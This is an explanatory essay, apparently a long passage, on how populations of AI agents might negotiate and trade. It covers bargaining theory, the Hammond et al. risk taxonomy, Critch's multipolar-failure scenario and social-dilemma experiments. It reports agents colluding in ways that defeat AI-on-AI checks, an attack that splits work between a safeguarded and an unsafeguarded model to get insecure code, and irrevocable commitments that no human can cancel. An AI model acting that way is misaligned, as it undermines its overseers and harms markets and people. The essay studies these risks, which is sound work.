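# How systems of many powerful AI agents might behave in the world, and what simulated negotiations and markets can show about it

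## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, making offers or using other programs. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose a man asks his agent to sell a bicycle for at least $40, and a woman asks hers to buy one for at most $60. The two agents find each other on an online marketplace, haggle in ordinary English for a dozen messages that no human reads, and settle on a price. Several hundred other pairs of agents are doing the same at that moment.

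A single sale of this kind is fairly easy to understand, but nobody yet knows what will happen when there are millions of them, when the agents bargain better than the people they represent, and when each agent's moves change the situation all the others face. Buyers might find bargains they would never have had time to look for. Sellers' agents might also keep prices high together, or a mistake shared by all the agents might affect the whole market before anybody noticed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although these systems will soon be dealing with each other. Researchers trying to fill this gap mostly put agents into small artificial settings and record what they do.

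### How far agents already deal with one another

Some of this has started. At the end of June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was launching a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The launch alone doesn't show that agents are trading there. Companies also let agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals while still working out how much authority the software should have, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July. In many of these cases the supplier's negotiator may well be human, whereas the bicycle sale has agents on both sides.

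Agents could also meet in spaces that programmers share, such as GitHub, a site for publishing and sharing code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a study of its coding tool that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This growth makes encounters between agents more likely, but the figure doesn't measure how often they happen.

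The use of agents in shopping lags behind. State of AI's *agentic commerce*, a page from an investor-run report on the industry, estimated that agents influenced roughly 20% of global online holiday spending in 2025 but completed only a small fraction of purchases from start to finish. "Influenced" may mean no more than a recommendation. AI companies evidently expect agents to do more. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client in a negotiation while still honouring a fair outcome. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols that would let agents communicate.

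### Teams and populations

The phrase "multi-agent system" can mean a team, in which several agents serve one principal, or a population, in which different agents serve different principals whose interests may clash. The bicycle market is a population, and the question of how systems of many powerful agents will behave in the world is mainly about populations.

Hammond and colleagues note several good reasons to deploy a team of agents. Parts of a job may have to happen separately and at the same time, one agent in charge of everything might face a hopelessly complex problem, or the principal may want a spare in case one fails. Anthropic's alignment researchers call such teams "AI organizations", meaning language-model agents that take different roles, talk to one another and work towards a common goal. They set up a consultancy and a software team, and found that the groups reached less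 ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did. This uncomfortable result concerns what a group of agents does for its one client, not how it would deal with agents working for someone else.

When a team works badly, its principal can rewrite every member's instructions, but nobody can do that for a population. Hammond and colleagues point out that a remedy that requires all agents to use the same learning algorithm, or that changes their objectives, will probably fail where self-interested firms develop the agents independently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets of AI agents, observes that where many users and organisations control the participants, there may also be no single party that can access the state of the entire system.

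Success also means something different for a population of agents than for a single one. Much AI safety research studies whether a system does what its principal wants. Every agent in a population can do that and the outcome can still be bad for everyone, because the principals want different things. For example, if the man's agent holds out for $58 and the woman's refuses to go above $42, both follow their orders, but the bicycle isn't sold.

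Today's agents seem better prepared for teams than for populations. They cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). They struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is the normal condition of a population. The boundary between teams and populations is not perfectly sharp. A firm may send a whole team of agents into a market, where the team acts as one trader, and a principal who gives two agents incompatible instructions has turned a team into a small population.

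### What numbers and capability add

People have bargained with strangers in crowded markets for thousands of years. One thing AI agents change is the speed. AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that human oversight in real time will often be impossible. They foresee "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It is plausible, though still a conjecture, that the pace could keep rising, because each user wants the best deal and an agent that bargains more often may find a better one.

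Developers can also copy an AI agent at will, whereas a market of human traders grows as people join it. Hammond and colleagues note that the vast cost of training a leading model can be spread over millions of instances.

Those instances resemble each other far more than people do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work within the shared code. A shared branch name matters little, but in a market, buyers' agents that reason alike might all go after the same bicycle with the same opening offer, and a misjudgement by one is probably a misjudgement by most. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, since deployed agents will have different histories and presumably different makers, but still less than among humans in the same situation.

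Capable agents also keep going for longer, partly because they get round obstacles that would once have stopped them. This matters because instructions leave so much out. In Anthropic's example, someone who tells an agent to buy new shoes has a size, a budget and perhaps a deadline in mind, but an agent that reads the order literally may pursue the shoes at the expense of everything else. The damage is small if the agent stops after five minutes, but it could be considerable if the agent runs for days among other agents that react to what it does. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should go back to its principal for guidance, NDTV Profit reported.

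Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of systems of many AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They expect more capable agents to avoid many failures when they share a goal, because they communicate and reason better. They are less hopeful when goals diverge, because a more capable agent is also better at getting what it wants at others' expense.

### The terms, on one sale

The bicycle sale illustrates most of the vocabulary that researchers use. A *reservation price* is the worst price that a buyer or seller would still accept, so the man's is $40 and the woman's is $60. Each side normally keeps its figure private, since a buyer's agent that reveals a limit of $60 will probably pay $60. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, demonstrates a way to handle this problem. A guest's agent deals with a hotel's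 agent, and a fixed program with no language model in it compares the guest's mandate with the hotel's sealed bid to determine whether a deal is possible. The guest must then approve before any money moves. Cognizant uses the program as a go-between because a language-model agent might reveal its limit or make concessions beyond its authority.

*Surplus* is the total gain that a deal, or a whole market, creates over no trade. If the bicycle changes hands at a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − p. Add the two and p drops out:

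(p − 40) + (60 − p) = 20

The surplus is $20 at any price between $40 and $60, and the price only divides it. At $45 the seller gets $5 and the buyer gets $15; at $58 the seller gets $18 and the buyer gets $2. If the agents fail to agree, both get nothing. A bargaining agent can therefore do well or badly both at closing available deals and at getting a large share of the surplus. A stubborn agent may get a larger share, but it may also lose the deal.

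*Efficiency* is the share of the largest possible surplus that the traders realised. With only one possible sale, it is 100% if the sale happens and zero if it doesn't. Suppose a second man would sell an equally good bicycle for $30 or more, and a second woman would pay at most $35. If the original pair trade with each other and so do the newcomers, the surplus is 20 + 5 = 25. If the woman with $60 instead buys from the man who would take $30, that one deal creates a surplus of 30. This is the largest possible, because the remaining buyer will not pay what the remaining seller wants. Two deals thus give an efficiency of 25/30, or about 83%, while one deal gives 100%, so the number of deals is a poor measure of how well a market works.

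The haggle over the bicycle is a *mixed-motive interaction*, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both agents want a deal, but at different prices. Such interactions fall between pure cooperation, where agents win or lose a prize as a team, and pure conflict, where they divide a fixed pot. Hammond and colleagues hold that practically every real-world strategic interaction of interest is mixed-motive, which is why the case gets so much attention.

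A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone acts that way. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps a single user, but if everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants appear full and nobody can book.

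*Self-play* tests an agent with copies of its own model, and *cross-play* tests it with agents that run on other models. Bargaining between the man's agent and the woman's is self-play if both run on the same Claude model and cross-play if they run on different ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which agents traded employees' belongings, included both kinds of market.

Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another version on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't predict how often real agents will conflict. But it is a reason not to judge an agent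 only by how well it works with agents of its own kind.

### Why researchers simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulations is that there is no population of millions of very capable agents to observe yet. By the time there is one, its rules and habits may be hard to change. Tomašev and colleagues think that, on the present course, a vast economy of agents will emerge without anyone having designed it.

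Learning from real failures also means suffering the damage they do. Automated trading algorithms far simpler than today's agents are usually blamed for setting off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a repeat in an agent economy that is "permeable", meaning that events in it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They suggest that higher-risk sectors may need to test agents first in a sealed environment, where a crash would do no harm outside.

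A simulation also lets an experimenter control what changes between sales. Suppose that in the records of a real marketplace, people with the newest model pay less for bicycles. The model may be the cause, or the people who pay for the newest model may also be more patient or know more about bicycles. An experimenter can run the same sale again with the same $40 and $60 and the same instructions, and replace only the buyer's model. If the price then shifts by more than it does between repeated runs of the same set-up, the model is responsible.

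Real records also rarely contain reservation prices, so when a negotiation in a live market fails, an observer cannot tell whether the agents missed $20 of possible gains or were right to stop because no price would have suited both. In a simulation, the experimenter sets both reservation prices and so can tell which happened, and can also calculate the efficiency of the whole market.

This control somewhat reduces *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. An agent with one bicycle to sell and no future customers may behave quite differently from one with a reputation to look after. Hammond and colleagues ask for both simulations and studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

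Researchers study systems of AI agents with methods that vary in how closely they resemble real deployment. Theorists start from assumptions about what agents want and derive what they should do. Other researchers have language models play small social-dilemma games with fixed payoffs and count how often the models cooperate. In staged negotiations, two models bargain over a deal. Simulated markets have many more buyers and sellers, and in shared-workspace experiments, agents use the same computers and code. A few trials have let agents trade people's actual possessions. Deployed systems also leave records of behavior with real stakes, but nobody set the reservation prices or held other conditions fixed.

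## What theory predicts when many capable agents interact

Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each has about a one in ten chance. One of them gets an AI agent that writes a tailored application to every employer in the field, and her chances go up. The other 99 soon get agents too, which brings everyone back to about one in ten. But employers now have far more applications to read and find it harder to pick the right people. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a working paper on the economics of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes this kind of congestion.

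Every agent in this example is aligned, in the sense that it acts on its principal's preferences. An applicant who gives up her agent while the others keep theirs only hurts herself. The situation is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. It is also a social dilemma if all 100 applicants would prefer a world without the agents. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. This doesn't mean that aligned agents usually produce such outcomes. A small fee per application might well fix the job market.

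### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Two agents that want the same bicycle don't share a goal in this sense, since only one of them can have it. *Conflict* is any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. It includes not only fighting but also overfishing a lake or failing to agree on a bicycle sale that would have benefited both sides.

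*Collusion* is cooperation where agents ought to compete, such as two sellers' agents both keeping prices high. This can happen without the agents' developers intending it, because an agent that learns from its own profits may discover that high prices are more profitable. Researchers have tested this possibility in simulated markets. Collusion would also undermine a popular approach to AI safety, in which one AI system checks another's work, because the check is unreliable if the two systems cooperate.

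These failures call for different remedies. Agents that share a goal can often avoid miscoordination by talking. One announces what it will do and the rest follow, since nobody gains by lying. This can still fail when they must decide in a split second. When goals differ, the agent making the announcement may well have a reason to lie.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven "risk factors", which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures:

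- *Information asymmetries*: one agent knows something that another needs to know, and has a reason to hide it. A buyer who can't trust the seller's word about a used car may walk away from a good one.
- *Network effects*: connections between agents can spread small faults and change how the whole group behaves. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it managed under 60%.
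- *Selection pressures*: training rewards some behaviour, and later users keep the agents that serve them well and drop the others. If success means beating other agents, the agents that survive may be the aggressive or deceptive ones.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another can set off a runaway reaction. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million.
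- *Commitment and trust*: agents miss a good deal if one of them can't rely on the other to carry out its part. Binding promises would help, but the means to make them also make threats more believable.
- *Emergent agency*: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony builds a mound although a single termite probably couldn't.
- *Multi-agent security*: an attacker can combine agents that seem safe one at a time. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, the attackers wanted code with security holes in it. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each produced it less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who divided the work between them succeeded 43% of the time.

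The evidence behind the list is uneven. Hammond and colleagues offer no case study for emergent agency because they knew of no clear example among advanced AI agents. The rewriting and coding experiments show that the mechanisms exist, but they used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The factors also overlap. For example, hidden information may start a conflict, the two sides may escalate it by reacting to each other, and lack of trust may prevent them from ending it.

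When many agents run on the same model, one network effect is that a shared error looks like agreement, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out. If five agents check an invoice and all approve it, a supervisor sees five confirmations, but the agents may share a blind spot, which would make their approvals worth little more than one.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors and says that safety tests of single agents cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. This is probably a little too strong, because a test on a single agent can show that it reveals its principal's reservation price, which other agents will very likely exploit. But no such test would have revealed the problem in the job market, where each agent works perfectly.

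### Why capable bargainers fail to agree

Conflict wastes something that both sides could have shared, which is a reason to expect very capable agents to avoid it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) examined why states fight even though war is costly and risky. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

The same arithmetic applies to a lawsuit. Suppose a supplier claims $100,000 from a customer, both know the supplier has a 60% chance of winning in court, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. On average, the supplier would get 60,000 − 10,000 = $50,000 from a trial, and the customer would lose 60,000 + 10,000 = $70,000. Any settlement between $50,000 and $70,000 is better for both than a trial, as long as neither likes risk. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined trial costs, so it exists whatever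 the odds in court. This makes it puzzling that two capable agents would ever fail to settle.

Fearon found essentially two answers that don't assume anyone is irrational. One is that the sides have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose some suppliers have strong evidence that only they know about, which raises their chance of winning to 80%. These suppliers won't accept less than $70,000, while the others will accept $50,000. The customer's agent can't tell them apart, and asking wouldn't help, because a supplier with a weak case would also claim to have a strong one.

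If the agent offers $70,000, every supplier settles. If it offers $50,000, suppliers with weak cases settle, but those with strong cases go to court and cost the customer $80,000 + $10,000 = $90,000 each. The low offer is cheaper on average if more than half the cases are weak. In that situation, a perfectly competent agent will make the low offer every time and end up in court with every supplier that has a strong case. *The Causes of War*, an outline for a university lecture, calls this the risk-return trade-off. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such problems, because they come from the agents' incentives and not from a lack of ability.

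### What hidden limits cost

The standard model of this problem, the sealed-bid double auction, gives an exact figure for the loss. A seller has a reservation price c and a buyer has a reservation price v. Each price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. The seller writes down an ask s while the buyer writes down a bid b. If b is at least as high as s, they trade at the midpoint, (b + s)/2; otherwise they don't trade.

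If both wrote down their true limits, they would trade whenever v is greater than c, which is half the time. But honesty doesn't pay here. Suppose the seller adds a margin according to this rule:

s = 2c/3 + 1/4

His asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, with a density of 3/2. Now let the buyer raise her bid slightly above b. She gets a few more deals, each worth v − b to her. However, she also pays half of the increase on every deal she would have got anyway, and the probability of such a deal is (3/2)(b − 1/4). Her best bid is the one at which the two effects cancel out:

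(3/2)(v − b) = (1/2)(3/2)(b − 1/4)

b = 2v/3 + 1/12

The same calculation for the seller, against a buyer who bids like this, leads back to the rule he started with. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the two rules form an equilibrium, which economists call linear because both rules are straight lines. Trade requires b ≥ s:

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4

v − c ≥ 1/4

The two therefore trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter. All possible pairs of c and v fill a square with an area of 1, and the pairs that lead to trade fill a right triangle in one corner with two sides of length 3/4. The triangle's area is (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, so the buyer and seller trade about 28% of the time, although the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost 50% of the time.

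The loss of surplus is smaller, because the deals they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Write d for the difference v − c. Positive values of d have a density of 1 − d, so the average surplus with honest bids would be

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

while the linear equilibrium achieves

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The efficiency is therefore (9/64)/(1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%.

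This model can be applied to the bicycle from the previous section, on a scale from $0 to $100. The man, who would accept $40, asks for $51.67, and the woman, who would pay $60, bids $48.33. They don't trade, so a surplus of $20 is lost. The woman's agent still made no mistake, and a more capable agent would make the same bid. Against sellers who follow the equilibrium rule, bidding $48.33 earns her $6.13 on average, counting failed sales as zero, whereas bidding $60 would earn her $4.59.

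In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can solve this problem completely. The theorem covers one buyer and one seller with independent private limits whose possible ranges overlap. If both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money, no set of rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's. They also showed that when limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest efficiency any procedure can reach is 27/32.

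One rule does produce honesty: the buyer pays the limit that the seller reports, and the seller receives the limit that the buyer reports. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so every worthwhile sale goes ahead. But the woman pays $40 for the bicycle and the man receives $60, so somebody else has to supply the missing $20. The theorem also applies to a trusted go-between, such as the fixed program in Cognizant's hotel example. The go-between can keep the limits secret, but if the price depends on them, each principal still has a reason to report a false one.

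The theorem's conditions also suggest ways to avoid its result. Where many people buy and sell the same good, a single bid hardly moves the price, so traders gain less from shading their bids. Agents might also be able to prove what they know. Hammond and colleagues point to theoretical work in which agents can reveal private information on the condition that it won't be used against them, which lets them reach efficient deals they otherwise couldn't. Software may be better at this than people, since one program can in principle read another's code. Nobody has yet put such methods to much practical use, but experimenters have begun to vary what negotiating agents know about each other.

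### Promises, threats and things that cannot be split

Fearon's other answer is that the parties may be unable to commit themselves. Both may know of a deal that would suit them but not make it, because one of them could break it later. Others may at first have little trust in AI agents to keep a deal, since their owners can create and delete them so easily. But AI agents may be able to make promises that people can't. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an agent that commits itself to erasing any private information it receives.

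The power to make such commitments also creates problems. Suppose the man's agent can bind itself irrevocably to refuse anything below $58. If the woman's agent finds out in time, the best it can do is pay $58 and keep a surplus of $2. It would do better to bind itself first, to pay no more than $42. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about the other, and if both make these commitments, no sale is possible.

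Researchers call this a *commitment race*. The agents in it may understand that a deal was available. Hammond and colleagues add that a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it, so the race gives principals a reason to hand over control to their agents. They cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" system as a warning. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear counter-attack even if the country's leaders were incapacitated, which made the threat more believable but left little chance to correct a mistake.

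Fearon also considered stakes that the parties cannot divide, such as a holy site, but thought them a weaker explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees. Most disputes involve several issues, so the side that gets the indivisible stake can give way on something else. It can also pay the other side, as a buyer does for a bicycle. As a last resort, the parties can draw lots, but this works only if the loser accepts the result, so the difficulty is again mostly one of commitment.

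### The case for optimism

Many good deals fail today because negotiating them takes too much time. For example, suppose a bakery's machines keep 40 neighbours awake. Each neighbour would pay $30 for quiet, or $1,200 in total, and soundproofing costs $800, so paying for it would leave them better off by $10 each on average. But they would have to meet, agree on how to split the cost and draw up a contract, and most people value an evening at more than $10. Their AI agents might negotiate the deal overnight for a few cents.

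The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using markets is costly. Economists also associate him with the claim that the parties to a dispute like the one over the bakery will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the legal rights, if those rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Shahidi and colleagues use the phrase "Coasean singularity", with a question mark, for a world in which AI agents bring the costs of using markets and bargaining close to zero. Agents could find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them.

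Shahidi and colleagues also expect bargaining to change. Classic models assume that people are impatient to finish negotiating. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start early, for example in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. This might lead to better matches. It might also remove one of the pressures to settle, since an agent that loses nothing by waiting can hold out.

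Cheap agents could also make better kinds of market practical. Deferred acceptance, a procedure economists have long known, matches workers and employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Everyone must rank all their options, and nobody wants to rank a thousand employers. An agent could work out the ranking from a paragraph about what its principal likes. Shahidi and colleagues also describe a job applicant who is afraid to ask about maternity leave because of what the question reveals. If all applicants commit their agents to asking every question the law permits, asking about leave no longer reveals anything.

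Tomašev and colleagues are hopeful about agent markets if people design them. They classify agent economies by permeability, or how closely they connect to the human economy, and by whether they are built on purpose or emerge from many separate deployments. They expect the present course to lead to an unplanned, highly permeable economy. A planned market could have fairer rules from the start, such as auctions in which every user's agent receives the same budget, so that rich users can't simply outbid poor ones.

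None of this removes the problem of private information. A neighbour of the bakery who would pay $30 has a reason to tell her agent to offer $5 and let the others pay the rest. If most neighbours do that, they won't raise the $800, however easily their agents can negotiate. Agents can therefore save deals that fail because haggling takes too much time and effort, but not necessarily those that fail because each side gains by misleading the other. Nobody knows which group is larger, and theory alone can't settle it. Shahidi and colleagues likewise call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

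### Critch's multipolar failure

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which cheap, fast trade between machines ends in disaster. "Multipolar" means with many powerful AI systems instead of one. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do the work of managers. Firms that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate more. The most automated firms, which Critch calls the "production web", trade mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from the rest of the economy.

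Goods become so cheap that regulators have no case against these firms, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers. By the time people realise the firms are not working for humanity's long-term good, everyone depends on them. The firms gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand better reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries give in. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Critch's term for this pattern is a "robust agent-agnostic process", one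 that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a firm that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down particular agents isn't enough. He wants agents that care strongly about human survival, but he also wants to reduce the pressure to compete and give firms more cooperative ways of dealing with each other. He argues that both approaches are valuable and probably necessary.

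Sceptics can reply that aligned agents, together with existing law and institutions, would be enough. A firm's owners need water too, so an automated chief executive that served them faithfully would warn them that supplies were running out and work as hard to secure water as to build factories. It could also seek a deal with other firms, which face the same danger. The law already helps people with opposing interests live together. Courts make promises credible by punishing those who break them, and governments can limit how much water a factory uses.

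This reply points to a weakness in the story. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from the early days of the software. That sounds like ordinary misalignment between each firm and its owners, so the story doesn't establish that aligned agents would lead to extinction. It also doesn't describe the individual decisions by which a faithful agent would let its owners die.

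But the reply is overstated. Suppose every board wants its automated chief executive to consult it before big decisions. Consultation takes days, and a rival that skips it wins the contracts, so each board tells its agent to stop asking, and the agent obeys. All the boards would be happier if everyone slowed down, but none wants to do so alone. This is the same problem as in the job market, and aligning each agent more closely with its board doesn't solve it.

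An agreement or a law might help, so the main dispute is over the quality of institutions. Hammond and colleagues accept that existing rules will cover some agents, for instance because people use them for jobs that are already regulated. They also find that the law on agents' contracts and on responsibility for the harm agents do is underdeveloped. Institutions do adapt. Shahidi and colleagues note that a 2024 European Union directive extended liability for defective products to software and its updates. But institutions may not adapt as fast as agents spread, and in Critch's version with competing countries, governments are under competitive pressure too.

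### What the assumptions leave open

A theoretical argument can establish that an outcome is possible and which assumptions produce it, but often not which of several outcomes will occur. With the same rules and equally rational agents, the double auction has other equilibria besides the linear one, which has an efficiency of 84%. In one, both sides treat 1/2 as the only acceptable price. The buyer bids 1/2 if the good is worth at least that much to her, and the seller asks 1/2 if his cost is no higher. Otherwise they bid 0 or ask 1 to avoid trading. They trade a quarter of the time, with an efficiency of 75%. In another equilibrium, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1. Efficiency is zero because nobody ever trades, and nobody can do better by changing only their own bid or ask.

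Agents from different developers may aim for different equilibria. One might consider it fair to split the surplus on the bicycle equally, at $50, while another insists on the usual price of similar bicycles, say $44. Economists have proposed several principles for choosing between such solutions, but Hammond and colleagues note that it is contentious whether there is always a "right" equilibrium. Agents built on the same model may find it easier to agree. Each might cooperate because it reasons that the other will probably make the same choice. Sellers' agents could use the same reasoning to keep prices high.

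Agents that learn may also never settle into stable behaviour. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, a single program using Q-learning is certain to find the best way to act, but several learning together can keep cycling through strategies instead. In some mathematical models, chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of learners grows, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems.

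Large differences in prices for the same product remained after the internet made them easy to compare, although, as Shahidi and colleagues recall, many economists had expected prices to become nearly identical. Perhaps people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. The theory correctly described a market in which searching takes no time or effort, but the internet did not create one. AI agents may come closer to doing so, although sellers can respond by making their prices harder to compare. Researchers can find out how often real agents reach a good equilibrium only by observing them interact.

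## Experiments with small social-dilemma games

The simplest experiments give each agent two choices and fix the payoff for every combination. Theorists have worked out what rational players would do in such games, so a researcher can compare an agent's behaviour with that prediction round by round.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the agents of two shops agree to send each other their sales figures every week. An agent can cooperate by sending the real figures or defect by making them up. If both cooperate, each shop gets 3 points. If only one cooperates, its shop gets nothing and the other shop gets 5. If both defect, each shop gets 1.

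In a single week, an agent does better by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two agents that reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, probably the most famous social dilemma.

If the exchange goes on week after week, an agent can punish the other for cheating. The harshest rule is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. Let w be the weight that an agent puts on the next round, so that a point next week is worth w points today. Against an agent that follows this rule, cooperating in every round is worth

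3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

while defecting now brings 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w

w ≥ 1/2

An agent that cheats gains 2 extra points in that round and loses 2 in every later round, and the losses outweigh the gain if w is above one half. The threat is also believable, because once each agent expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

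The weight w can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with these payoffs, in which a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. That makes w 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, so permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

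The condition shows only that cooperation can last. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever w is. The calculation also fails if both agents know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

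### A lake with five fishing agents

Other dilemmas involve a shared resource that the parties can use up. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in one lake.

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all five decisions at once and then publishes each agent's catch. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything for the rest of the run. A run lasts at most 12 months.

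If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so all five can keep fishing at that rate and catch 120 tons each over the year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

An agent can still gain by cheating. If one takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons double to only 80. To bring the lake back to 100 tons, the five must leave 50 in the water the next month, so they can catch only 6 each. Over the two months, the cheat ends up 6 tons ahead of where it would have been, and each of the others ends up 4 tons behind.

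GovSim has two more scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. In all three, the agents have to make their first decision before they have communicated with each other.

### From learning agents to language models

Researchers first studied such dilemmas with agents that could not talk. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and Perolat and colleagues published *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation*. Both teams used grid worlds, simple maps made of squares where agents move around and collect things such as apples. In the world Perolat's team built, apples grow back only near other apples, so once agents pick a patch bare, nothing grows back there.

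These agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned from their rewards, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written about such games. To cooperate, the agents also had to learn a whole pattern of moves, such as leaving the last few apples alone, rather than a single action. Piatti and colleagues modelled GovSim's measures of success on the ones that Perolat's team used.

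Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2) play 1,224 ten-round games against each other and themselves. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, and called the choices "Option J" and "Option F". GPT-4 earned the most points overall.

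The experimenters then looked more closely at the prisoner's dilemma, with 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 if only one side defects. They added a simple program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then retaliated by defecting in all the others. This earned it 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned it 72. But the program got 10 points instead of 82, so their combined score was 100 instead of 154.

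Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium in a game with a known end, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 had worked that out. A player who reasons by backward induction would defect in the first round too, and GPT-4 did not. It also played no differently in the last round, and it did not respond when the experimenters varied the chance of another round, although that chance matters most in the theory. It did start to forgive when they pointed out that the other player might make mistakes.

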